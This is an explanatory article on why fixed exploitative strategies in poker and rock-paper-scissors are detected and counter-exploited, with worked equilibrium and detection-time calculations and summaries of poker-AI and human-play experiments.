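# Why fixed exploitative strategies get detected and counter-exploited, and what adaptivity an exploitative agent needs

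## What is an exploitative strategy, and what does it expose?

An exploitative strategy targets the mistakes of one particular opponent in a competitive game such as poker. Equilibrium play, which poker players call balanced or game-theoretically optimal, does not depend on who the opponent is, and in two-player zero-sum games it guarantees a minimum average result against anyone. An exploitative player gives up that guarantee for the chance of a larger profit. But a strategy tuned to someone else's lopsided play is itself lopsided, and an opponent who notices can exploit it, which is usually called counter-exploitation.

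Most of the research uses poker, usually in small laboratory versions, but a few developers have run exploitative bots on real sites. One of these bots, Patrick, is the subject of *Playing the Player* (2025). Rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain the basic ideas.

### The guarantee behind equilibrium play

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. In a repeated game, the players meet for many rounds and add up the payoffs. A pure strategy prescribes one action for each situation. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and the player draws an action at random using those probabilities. The draw must use private randomness, which the opponent cannot observe, because an opponent who saw the draw before each round of rock-paper-scissors would win every round.

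A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two-player zero-sum games have a further property, which *Approximate exploitability* (2020) states as an equation:

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = v

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies and u₁ is the first player's average payoff. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent. The middle is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first player to. These two amounts are equal, and their common amount v is called the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy earns at least the value on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0 and the equilibrium strategy plays each throw a third of the time.

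A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) defines a strategy's exploitability as how much more a best-responding opponent wins against it than that opponent would win at equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.

### One opponent, worked through

Suppose an opponent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and each round is worth one unit. Paper beats rock (0.40) and loses to scissors (0.30), so it earns +0.10 per round. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper equally often, so it earns 0. Scissors earns 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The equilibrium strategy plays all three equally and averages 0 against any opponent, including one who only plays rock.

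The best response is therefore to play paper every time, for 0.10 per round. But a player who always throws scissors takes a full unit per round from it. The original opponent's mistake had an exploitability of 0.10, and the strategy that punishes it has an exploitability of 1. One round of scissors wipes out the profit of ten rounds of exploitation. (The scissors player is now just as exposed, to rock.)

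One precaution is to exploit only part of the time. Suppose the player throws paper with probability w and otherwise follows the equilibrium strategy. Against the 40/30/30 opponent, this earns an average of 0.10w per round, because the equilibrium part contributes nothing. Overall, the player throws paper with probability (1 + 2w)/3 and rock and scissors with probability (1 − w)/3 each, so an opponent who always throws scissors wins an average of (1 + 2w)/3 − (1 − w)/3 = w per round.

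| Weight w on paper | Earns against 40/30/30 | Loses to constant scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Mixing in this way reduces gain and risk by the same proportion, so their ratio stays at ten to one for every w above zero.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, give the general rule that a player who uses a best response with probability p and equilibrium play otherwise is at most p times as exploitable as the best response. That limit can still be high. In their tests on a small poker game, mixing the two equally produced strategies with an exploitability of up to 2.04 chips per hand, compared with about 6.1 for the most exploitable strategy possible. Other methods offer a better trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable, notably the restricted Nash response, a counter-strategy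 computed as if the opponent follows the player's model of them with probability p and otherwise plays freely.

### Why the most profitable exploit is also the most visible

The exploiter in the example did not need to randomise, and this is true in general. A mixed strategy's average payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Against any given opponent strategy, mixed or not, some pure strategy therefore does at least as well as every mixture (*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, 2023). Mixing can match the best response only when several actions tie for best.

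A best response also does not scale with the size of the opponent's mistake. Against an opponent who plays 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, the best response is still to play paper every time. The gain shrinks to 0.01 per round, but the exposure is still 1. Li and Huang found the same pattern in poker, where the most exploitable counter-strategy they plotted, at 3.01 chips per hand, was the full best response to the mildest opponent. Near equilibrium, many actions are almost equally good, but a best response always plays the best one, however small its advantage.

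In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can spot a deterministic strategy within a few rounds. This is harder in poker, because the player's actions still vary with their private cards, and opponents see the bets but often not the cards behind them. But without randomisation, the bets reveal more about those cards. If a player always bets with certain cards and never with others, each bet narrows down what they could hold, and how often they bet is a clue to the rule they follow.

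An opponent who faces a fixed strategy also has an easier problem than playing the game well in general, because the other player is in effect part of the environment and only a single-agent decision problem remains. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Beyond Reasoning* to test Solly, their program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They froze Solly and trained a small neural network to beat it, with random exploration switched off for the final measurement. Solly had played roughly level with elite human players, but in the two-player game it won only 44% of 1,000 hands against this network.

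### What equilibrium play forgoes in poker

Equilibrium play can never win on average in rock-paper-scissors, but it can in poker, and a few of poker's rules are enough to show why. Each player holds hidden cards. Forced bets (antes, or a small and a big blind) put money in the pot, and players then take turns to check, bet, call, raise or fold. A player who folds gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the players compare their hands at a showdown and the better one wins. A "hand" also means one complete deal, and players measure win rates in big blinds per 100 hands, or bb/100, so a profit of 0.10 big blinds per hand is 10 bb/100. Commercial poker rooms usually keep a share of the pot, called the rake, which makes the game slightly worse than zero-sum for the players, so two equally good players will both lose to the house.

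Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁸ states (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011, *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*), so researchers often use two much smaller games. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a three-card deck (jack, queen, king), and there is a single bet of one chip. Leduc hold'em uses a six-card deck with two cards of each rank. Each player gets one private card, and a public card is revealed between two rounds of betting. Both games are small enough for a computer to calculate equilibria, best responses and exploitability as precisely as needed.

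Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, made that calculation for a set of deliberately flawed Kuhn players. They compared what an equilibrium strategy earns with what a best response earns, in chips per hand averaged over both seats:

| Opponent in Kuhn poker | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Folds or checks everything | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| "Calling station": calls far too often | 0.096 | 0.375 |
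| Bets or calls with any card | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| "Maniac": bluffs every jack, calls with every queen | 0 | 0.250 |
| "Nit": bets and calls only with the king | 0 | 0.250 |

Equilibrium play wins only a seventh of what could be won from the habitual folder, and it gains nothing from the nit's errors. The habitual folder folds even a king, the best card in the deck, which loses money against any opponent who bets, including one who isn't trying to exploit it. The nit never bluffs with a jack and never calls with a queen, but an equilibrium opponent bets and calls at frequencies that make bluffing with a jack earn the same on average as checking, and calling with a queen the same as folding. The nit therefore loses nothing by making these choices in the wrong proportion, just as a rock-paper-scissors player loses nothing on average by throwing too much rock against an opponent who throws each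 option a third of the time.

To profit from the nit, a player has to leave equilibrium. One best response bets every jack and king, checks every queen, and calls only with the king. This earns the 0.25 chips because the nit folds its queens to the bluffs. Going through the six possible deals in each seat shows that an opponent who knows the strategy can win 5/12 of a chip per hand from it, about 0.42, mostly by calling those bluffs. The possible loss is still larger than the gain, but the ratio is much lower than the ten to one of the rock-paper-scissors example, so it evidently depends on the game and the mistake.

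### Opponent models, fixed play and adaptive play

In practice, an exploiter works from an opponent model, an estimate built from past play or assumed in advance, rather than the exact knowledge of the opponent's strategy assumed so far. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method starts by assuming equilibrium play and updates the estimate with observations. For each action, it adds the observed count to the count expected from N imaginary hands at equilibrium frequencies, then divides by the total number of real and imaginary hands. Applied to rock-paper-scissors with N = 30, an opponent who threw 40 rocks in 100 real rounds gets an estimated rock frequency of (10 + 40)/130, or 38.5%. Keeping the estimate closer to equilibrium is sensible because a perfectly balanced player will throw 40 or more rocks in 100 rounds about one time in ten.

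Mistaken opponent models cost money even when nobody is counter-exploiting. Caen and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise and exploit twelve flawed Leduc players that it had not faced in training. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did against the same players. Most of that gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, without which the average drops to about 0.04. Against a player who called a little too often, the network did 0.171 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy.

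A fixed, or static, strategy is a rule that does not change in response to what the opponent does from game to game. It can be random. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one-third is a fixed strategy, and so is always playing paper. Being fixed does not harm an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player could publish its probabilities and still be guaranteed at least the game's value on average. An exploitative strategy that is fixed keeps its weakness for as long as play continues.

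An adaptive strategy changes in response to the opponent's play. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, describe a simple version that starts with equilibrium play and shifts towards exploiting the weaknesses it observes. They point out that, outside certain restricted methods, this shift makes the player exploitable, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment. Pluribus itself does not adapt to its opponents. What a player loses by not adapting can be measured as regret, the gap between what it earned and what its best single fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. Over 1,000 rounds against the 40/30/30 opponent, an equilibrium player never does badly on average but finishes with a regret of about 100 units.

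### More than two players

With three or more players, the guarantee fails in general, and Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* notes that a player can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy. One reason is that players may choose strategies from different equilibria, and the combination may not be an equilibrium. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one separately will probably not end up evenly spaced.

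The same thing happens in poker with three players and a four-card deck. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of equilibria in which the second player can shift up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third without changing its own payoff or leaving equilibrium. They also showed that when the second and third players take their strategies from different members of the family, the second can lose 1/32 of a chip per hand, compared with 1/48 in every equilibrium of the family. Equilibrium-style play can still be very strong in practice, as when Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker. But that is an empirical result about those opponents, and "exploitability" is less clearly defined in six-player poker than in two-player poker.

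### Two meanings of "detected"

An opponent can detect an exploitative player, and so can an online poker room's security staff if the player is a program. The opponent looks for a pattern it can profit from, and if it finds one, the exploitative player loses its edge and then begins to lose. The security staff check whether the player is human and close the account if it isn't.

In Great Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 16 use of third party software* requires operators that prohibit certain software to take measures to deter, prevent and detect it. Under the accompanying guidance, operators warn customers that other customers may be able to exploit a program that gambles for them. Ontario's regulator, AGCO, also requires measures against suspected bots.

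A player can face either risk without the other. A bot that plays perfect equilibrium poker against one opponent can't be exploited, but it still breaks the rules of a site that bans bots. A person who bluffs far too often may lose steadily for years without attracting the security team's attention. Sites' detection rates are hard to establish. Card Player reports that PokerStars told regulators it detects 88.96% of all bots, but a site cannot count the bots it has missed, so that percentage must rest on an estimated total.

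## How quickly can an opponent learn a fixed strategy?

An exploiter's opponent sees actions and has to infer the probabilities behind them. If a balanced player would bet half the time in some situation and the exploiter bets 60% of the time, no single bet reveals the difference. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) analyses repeated games in which players watch one another for departures from an agreed strategy. The players need a statistical test, which will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real departure. They can be certain that someone has departed only when that player takes an action that the agreed strategy never takes.

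### How many observations it takes

Suppose balanced play takes an action with probability p, and a learner suspects that the exploiter takes it with probability p + d. The learner keeps a ratio that starts at 1. After each observation, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of what happened under p + d divided by the probability under p. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the learner multiplies the ratio by 1.2 when the exploiter takes the action and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/a is at most a, so a learner who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm waits for a ratio of 20.

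If the true probability is p + d, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by a fixed amount per observation, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for small d is close to d²/[2p(1 − p)]. The logarithm has to reach ln(1/a), so the learner needs roughly

n ≈ 2p(1 − p) ln(1/a) / d²

observations. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.05, a 10-point deviation takes about 150 observations and a 5-point deviation about 600. (The same arithmetic limits how soon an exploiter can notice that its opponent has changed.)

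In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) prove an upper limit of this form on the average detection time, plus a small constant. For the 10-point example, the limit is 160 observations. They also simulated a grid soccer game, mixing varying amounts of a timid policy into equilibrium play, and detection times followed the 1/d² rule. The rule also held in another simulation where the monitor did not know the size of the deviation in advance.

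The 150 observations are an average, and a is only the risk of a false alarm. A learner who stops at 150 observations and keeps false alarms to 5% will miss a 10-point deviation nearly a quarter of the time. A learner who doesn't know where to look can check 100 possible weaknesses at once and keep the overall false-alarm risk at 5% by waiting for a ratio of 2,000. This raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 7.6, and the average number of observations only from 150 to about 380.

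Whether a strategy is fixed also affects how quickly an opponent can learn it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies a player who tries out strategies in practice games before choosing one to use. The number of practice games required grows with ln(1/a) against an opponent who never changes, as in the formula above, but with 1/a if the opponent may adapt between games. At an error rate of a = 5%, ignoring constants, these factors are about 3 and 20.

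A learner can quickly detect the rock-paper-scissors exploiter who always throws paper. Each paper triples the ratio against equilibrium play, so the ratio passes 20 in the third round, or in the fourth if the learner also has to consider constant rock and constant scissors. For a more cautious exploiter who mixes paper into equilibrium play with weight w, the formula reduces to about 3/w² rounds, which is 12 rounds at w = 0.5, 75 at w = 0.2 and 300 at w = 0.1. This exploiter gains 0.10w per round against the 40/30/30 opponent, so it collects about 0.3/w before the learner is likely to notice. A milder exploit therefore earns more before detection but takes much longer; it earns about 0.6 units in 12 rounds at w = 0.5 and about 3 units in 300 rounds at w = 0.1.

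### From observations to poker hands

A situation that comes up once in 20 hands multiplies these numbers by 20:

| Deviation from a 50% frequency | Observations needed | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 37 | 750 |
| 10 points | 150 | 3,000 |
| 5 points | 600 | 12,000 |
| 2 points | 3,700 | 75,000 |

Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) point out in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* that a program may play only 50 or 100 hands against a given human. Over so few hands, even the 20-point deviation could go unnoticed.

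The table also assumes the learner sees each relevant decision in full. In poker, a fold usually ends the hand with the cards still hidden, so a learner can count how often the other player bets but not how often they bet with a weak hand. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) treats each finished hand as a set of possible histories, which has one member after a showdown and several after a fold. The learner's own play can make this worse, because a learner that never enters a situation gets no data about what the other player does there, and its estimate may never become correct.

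Some methods fail to converge on the opponent's strategy even with plentiful data. One common method draws a few candidate strategies at random before the match and weights them by how well they fit the play so far. In Ganzfried's example, a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock 80% of the time, and the three candidates throw it 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. No weighting of those three can produce an estimate above 50%, however long the match lasts. Ganzfried's alternative searches the whole space of strategies for the most probable one. It converges on the true strategy if different strategies produce different observations and every relevant situation keeps coming up.

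This method ended up earning 0.573 chips per hand, out of a possible 0.576, when it played 3,000 hands of Kuhn poker against each of 100 randomly generated fixed opponents. The three shortcut methods levelled off at between 0.537 and 0.557 after a few hundred hands. Their models were wrong, but they still took at least 93% of the available profit because a learner only needs a model good enough to pick the right response. However, random opponents play badly and the learner knew the distribution they came from, so they were easy to exploit. Every method beat the best equilibrium strategy (0.173) from the first hand.

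The learner can reduce these hand counts by pooling similar situations. If an exploiter bluffs 10 percentage points too often in five related situations, each arising once in 20 hands, the learner sees a relevant decision every four hands and needs about 600 hands instead of 3,000. This only works if the deviation is similar in all five. Learners can also pool their records. A fixed strategy plays the same way against everybody, so ten players who have each seen 300 hands of it have 3,000 hands between them.

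Prior knowledge of common player types helps too, because the learner can choose among a few known patterns instead of estimating every frequency from scratch. The bot Patrick worked partly this way. *Playing the Player* describes it betting a weak pair for value against a known calling station, and repeatedly raising to take the blinds from players whose statistics showed they folded too much.

Murgoci and colleagues measured how much an agent can gain from the earlier hands of a session when it already knows what kinds of player to expect. They trained it with eight flawed types of Leduc player and copies of itself, then tested it on those eight types and on twelve variants it had never met. With the record of earlier hands, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the familiar types and 1.16 against the new ones. Without the record, the same agent won 0.54 and 0.52. About half of its winnings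 therefore came from what it learned during the session, against familiar and new types alike. But most of these players had gross flaws (the "maniac" raises 95% of the time), and a well-made exploitative strategy would give the agent much less to exploit.

### What learners managed in experiments

Hoehn and colleagues tested learning in Kuhn poker, where the small deck makes some folded cards obvious. After they excluded plainly bad moves, the learner had to estimate only two frequencies, how often the fixed opponent called a bet with a queen and how often it bluffed with a jack. In equilibrium, both frequencies are one third. The learner explored for a set number of hands, estimated the two frequencies, and then switched to a best response.

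Against one typical opponent, which did these things 17% and 20% of the time, the learner needed about 200 hands to get close to the maximum profit. Against most of the other five opponents, it needed several hundred. The formula gives a similar estimate of 200 to 300 hands, because deviations of 13 to 16 percentage points from one-third take 50 to 75 observations to detect, and the exploring strategy reached each decision about once every four hands. The match is partly luck, since the learner only had to identify which of six possible best responses was right, not establish that the opponent was off equilibrium.

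Because that task is easier, a learner could profit long before it had finished learning. Switching to exploitation at hand 50, after seeing each decision about a dozen times, gave close to the best total in matches of up to 400 hands. Learners that started with a wrong estimate did much worse when it was weighted as 20 imaginary observations rather than two. The first player in Kuhn poker also has many safe equilibrium strategies, and those that bet the king more than about 70% of the time revealed the opponent's habits faster, with no loss of guaranteed value.

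People learn less reliably than the formula suggests. Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, had people play rock-paper-scissors against bots that followed simple rules. Brockbank's thesis, *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (2023), reports that each of 217 students played 300 rounds against one of seven bots. The bot followed its rule 90% of the time and otherwise made one of the other two throws. A student who ignored the pattern would win 33% of rounds, and one who knew the rule could win 90%.

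| What the bot's next throw depended on | Students' win rate |
|---|---|
| Its own last throw, or the student's (four bots) | 59–67% |
| Its own last throw and who won the round (two bots) | 40–41% |
| Its last two throws and who won the round (one bot) | 34% |

Students learned the four simplest rules quickly. Against the two middle bots, they did better than chance only in the last 100 rounds, and reliably only after ties, so they had probably learned only part of the rule. The third result, 34%, was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so it is not evidence of learning.

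The students had enough data but lacked the right hypothesis. If a learner is testing the right rule, a prediction that comes true 90% of the time instead of 33% stands out within about five rounds. Even a learner that started by giving equal weight to all 19,683 (3⁹) rules of the same form as the hardest bot's would need only about 20 rounds to establish that its opponent was not playing at random. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with results from an agent built on a language model. When the agent had to propose its own hypotheses about the bots, it succeeded and failed against much the same ones as people did. When it was given a description of each bot's strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven.

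People also reveal their strategies more through the order of their moves than through how often they make each one. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) proposes a way to test whether someone is following a stated mixed strategy. The test compares how often the player chooses each action with the stated probabilities, and it counts runs (unbroken stretches of the same action) to check whether the choices are independent. Counting runs catches a player who keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order. This player chooses each action equally often, as the equilibrium strategy requires, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the cycle.

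Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer, and rejected uniform random play for 195 of them (39%). Of those, 178 failed the runs test, 27 failed the frequency test, and ten failed both. Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 were following the equilibrium strategy, but 50 rounds are too few to show that, because by the formula they are enough to detect only deviations of about 16 points or more. For a human exploiter, good frequencies won't help much if the sequence is predictable. A program with a good random number generator doesn't have this problem.

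Current software may not share people's limitations either. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, play 300-round games against Brockbank and Vul's bots under conditions close to those of the human players. The stronger models won more often than people and beat more complex bots. The researchers then used an automated search to write short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best program for people did. These language models are already a generation or more old, so an exploiter that relies on opponents being as limited as Brockbank's students takes a considerable risk.

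An opponent can quickly learn a blunt fixed exploit in a simple game, and the exploiter may well be easier to learn than its target. It takes about 300 rounds to establish that a 40/30/30 opponent throws too much rock, but only three or four to establish that an exploiter always throws paper. One opponent working alone would need thousands of hands to learn a deviation of 5 or 10 points in an uncommon poker situation, and most pairs of players never play that many. The Kuhn results lie in between, but Kuhn poker has only two numbers to learn, so learning should usually be slower in full-sized poker.

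### A ceiling on what the exploiter can take

An opponent can also limit the exploiter's winnings without ever detecting anything, as long as it has low regret against its best single choice in hindsight.

Let u(x, y) be the exploiter's average payoff when it plays strategy x and the opponent plays y, and let v be the value of the game to the exploiter. The exploiter may change strategy in any round. Let x̄ be the average of its strategies over T rounds, and let R be the opponent's total regret over those rounds.

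1. The opponent's best single choice in hindsight would have held the exploiter to a total of T × min over y of u(x̄, y).
2. No strategy guarantees more than the value of the game, so that minimum is at most v.
3. By the definition of regret, the exploiter's actual total is the amount in step 1 plus R. It is therefore at most Tv + R.

The exploiter's average payoff per round is at most v + R/T, so its edge over v shrinks towards zero if the opponent's regret R grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

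In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can keep its regret low by choosing throws at random, with each throw's weight growing exponentially with what it would have earned so far. If the opponent sees every throw and knows the match will last T rounds, the standard bound on its expected regret is √(2T ln 3). Over 10,000 rounds, this limits the exploiter's expected winnings to about 148 units, or 0.015 per round. Constant paper would win 1,000 units on average over the same number of rounds against an opponent who always played 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. The bound holds for any strategy the exploiter uses, including one designed to mislead the opponent.

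A fixed exploiter does even worse. Its average strategy is the strategy it always plays, so a best response pushes the minimum in step 1 below v by that strategy's exploitability. The exploiter who throws paper with weight w can win at most √(2T ln 3) − wT, which never exceeds about 0.55/w, however long the match. At w = 0.1 this limit is 5.5 units, consistent with the 3 units it could expect to collect before detection.

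The proof applies only to two-player zero-sum games in which the opponent has private randomness. The figure of 148 also depends on full feedback, meaning the opponent learns after every round what each alternative would have earned. Poker doesn't provide this because, as Ganzfried notes, a player who bets a king and sees a fold learns nothing about what checking would have earned. Some low-regret algorithms use only the payoffs they receive, but they learn more slowly, and a real poker game has far more than three strategies to compare. Hoehn and colleagues adapted one of these algorithms, Exp3, to choose among seven candidate strategies in Kuhn poker. After 900 hands it still hadn't reached the maximum profit against a fixed opponent.

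## What does a fixed strategy lose once it has been learned?

An exploiter profits until its opponent finds the right reply, then starts losing. Constant paper earns 0.10 per round against the 40/30/30 opponent, so if that opponent switches to constant scissors, it wins back 100 rounds of profit in ten. The outcome of a match therefore depends on how long the opponent takes to notice the exploit and how long the exploiter then takes to notice that the opponent has changed.

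A fixed exploiter doesn't react when the opponent learns its strategy, so it keeps losing until the match ends. If the opponent learns after t of N rounds, constant paper finishes with 0.10t − (N − t), which is positive only if t is more than 10/11 of N. In a 1,000-round match, the opponent would have to miss the pattern for more than 909 rounds, but three or four are enough to see it. Mixing paper into equilibrium play with weight w leaves that fraction unchanged, because gain and loss shrink together, but the opponent takes longer to learn the pattern. At w = 0.1 the opponent needs about 300 rounds, so the fixed exploiter ends with a loss in any match longer than about 330 rounds. The Kuhn strategy that exploits the nit gains 1/4 of a chip per hand and can lose 5/12 once the opponent learns it, so it breaks even if the learning takes 5/8 of the match.

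An exploiter that watches its opponent can do better. Suppose it keeps a ratio like the learner's, comparing a suspected new strategy with the old 40/30/30, and returns to equilibrium play when the ratio passes 20. If the opponent switches to constant scissors, each throw multiplies the ratio by 1/0.3, so the exploiter stops after three rounds. If the opponent instead moves to 30% rock, 30% paper and 40% scissors, it wins only 0.10w per round, but the exploiter takes about 104 rounds on average to detect the change.

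| Weight w on paper | Gain before the opponent notices | Loss to constant scissors | Loss to 30/30/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At w = 0.2, the exploiter comes out ahead against the blunt reply but loses to the subtle one. Only the mildest exploit in the table comes out ahead against both. These figures are biased in the exploiter's favor, because they assume it knows which change to look for.

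### Building a counter-strategy from observed hands

In poker, the clearest measurements of what a learned strategy can lose come from the University of Alberta. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), built strategies to beat particular programs at two-player limit Texas hold'em. Their method, frequentist best response, has four steps:

1. Record the target playing a very large number of hands, with every card visible, including folded ones.
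2. Group similar situations together, because the full game is too large for the calculation. The simplified game has about 6.45 billion states.
3. In each group, count how often the target folded, called and raised, and take those frequencies as its strategy. Where there are no observations, assume that it calls.
4. Calculate the best response to this model within the simplified game.

The result depends heavily on which opponent the target plays in the recorded hands. Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, a thesis on the same work, explains why recording the target against itself works badly. A fold ends the hand and cuts off further data, and a program playing itself seldom reaches situations that it avoids. One target, PsOpti4, considered at most three bets per round and didn't add a fourth to its count of the pot. It never reached a fourth bet against itself,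 so self-play would never have revealed the flaw. The researchers therefore used a simple opponent that never folds, and calls and raises equally often.

Exploiting weak targets took much less data than exploiting strong ones. A counter-strategy built from 10,000 hands beat A80, a very exploitable program. Against S2298, which was close to equilibrium, it took 600,000 hands of data just to break even. Johanson usually used a million. A real opponent would have far less data, so these experiments show how much a fixed strategy can lose to a very well-informed opponent, but give little indication of how soon those losses would begin.

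### Wins against the target, losses against the rest

Johanson and colleagues built a counter-strategy to each of seven programs and played it against all seven and CFR5, a program that approximates an equilibrium. They reported results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The small bet in limit hold'em equals the big blind, so ten of those units make 1 bb/100. The table below converts their results to bb/100 and averages each counter-strategy's matches against the seven programs it was not built to beat.

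| Target | Counter-strategy's win (bb/100) | CFR5's win against the same target | Counter-strategy's average against the other seven | Its worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 13.7 | 3.6 | −16.7 | −23.1 |
| PsOpti6 | 33.0 | 12.3 | −6.3 | −9.7 |
| A60 | 217.0 | 9.3 | −47.2 | −70.1 |
| A80 | 104.8 | 4.1 | −31.8 | −55.7 |
| S1239 | 10.6 | 7.0 | −1.1 | −8.9 |
| S1399 | 11.8 | 6.8 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
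| S2298 | 3.3 | 1.7 | −0.2 | −5.0 |

The results involving PsOpti4 or PsOpti6 are accurate to about 2 bb/100 and the others to about 0.2.

A60 and A80 are the most relevant targets because they were attempts at exploitative strategies. Once a counter-strategy had learned them, A60 lost 217 bb/100 and A80 lost 105, while a player who folds every hand loses only 75. The other five targets aimed at equilibrium and lost between 3 and 33. The comparison probably overstates how much exploitative strategies lose in general, since the researchers describe A60 and A80 as failed attempts, and a better exploitative strategy might lose less.

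The counter-strategies are fixed exploiters too, and they did badly against opponents other than their targets. All six counter-strategies built for other targets lost to A60, a poor program, by 4.8 to 55.7 bb/100. They lost simply because they faced players different from the ones they were built to exploit. Their opponents were not learning and had not been designed to beat them.

A small difference between opponents could be enough to make a counter-strategy fail. PsOpti6 is a later variant of PsOpti4, but the counter-strategy that beat PsOpti4 by 13.7 bb/100 lost to PsOpti6 by 16.3 bb/100. Exploits did transfer within one family of programs. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the computation ran. The counter-strategy to S1399 beat S1239 by 7.5 bb/100, but this was about 30% less than the counter-strategy built against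 S1239 won.

### Why the counter-strategies are brittle

Johanson calls these strategies brittle and warns that they can suffer large losses if the model is wrong or the opponent changes strategy. Part of the reason is that a best response commits fully to a small advantage, even one that exists only because of an error in the model. For example, a bluff that risks one chip to win two breaks even if the opponent folds a third of the time. If the modeled fold rate is 35%, the best response always bluffs, for an expected profit of 0.05 chips. If the true rate is 31%, the same bluff loses 0.07 chips on average. Against an opponent who has noticed the constant bluffing and never folds, it loses a whole chip every time.

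The other part concerns situations with little or no data. Where the target has never been seen to act, the model defaults to a call. The best response to someone who always calls is to bet every hand that is likely to win and never bluff. The calculated strategy may even steer play towards these situations because they look profitable. Johanson tried other defaults, such as always raising, and found that always calling worked best, though the choice mattered less as the data grew.

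Problems can also arise where the model is confident. If it gives a raise by the target at some point a probability of zero, every reply to that raise has the same calculated value, so the program chooses arbitrarily between good and terrible ones. This does no harm against the target, but a different opponent may raise there regularly.

The 2007 paper introduced the restricted Nash response as a remedy.

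### A fixed exploiter against a program that learns

Few early experiments put a fixed exploiter against an opponent that could learn, but Billings (2006) reports one in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*. Anti-Poki was a set of rules written to beat Poki, an older Alberta program, at two-player limit hold'em. In matches of at least 20,000 hands, it won 38.5 bb/100 from Poki but lost 17.8 bb/100 to Aadapti, a fairly simple program that slowly learned persistent patterns in its opponents' play.

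It is hard to tell how much of that loss came from learning. Three fixed programs that approximated equilibrium also beat Anti-Poki, by 5.4 to 15.6 bb/100. Aadapti lost to all three, so it was probably the weaker player in general, but it won at least as much from Anti-Poki as they did, which suggests that learning helped. However, its margin over the best of the three is within the uncertainty of the results. Anti-Poki was also less vulnerable to Aadapti than Poki, the program it was designed to beat, which lost 55 bb/100.

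### How people find the holes in a fixed program

Two well-documented matches show how strong players learned a program's weaknesses over thousands of hands. Both programs aimed for equilibrium play, so the matches don't show how an exploitative program would fare, but such a program would start with larger weaknesses.

In the first match, PsOpti1, one of the three equilibrium-style programs that beat Anti-Poki, played 7,030 hands of two-player limit hold'em in 2003 against Gautam Rao, a leading online player known as "thecount". Rao began with his usual very aggressive style, which works against people who fold under pressure, but PsOpti1 would call to the end with only a queen or jack high. After 3,700 hands Rao was 200 small bets behind, having lost 300 in one stretch of fewer than 400 hands. He stopped to reconsider and returned with a less aggressive approach. Over the next 1,100 hands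 he won about 600 small bets, although he credited some of this to good cards.

Billings points out that Rao knew PsOpti1 did not model its opponents. Testing a human opponent methodically reveals a pattern that the opponent may use, but Rao could probe PsOpti1 as predictably as he liked because nothing he did would change its play.

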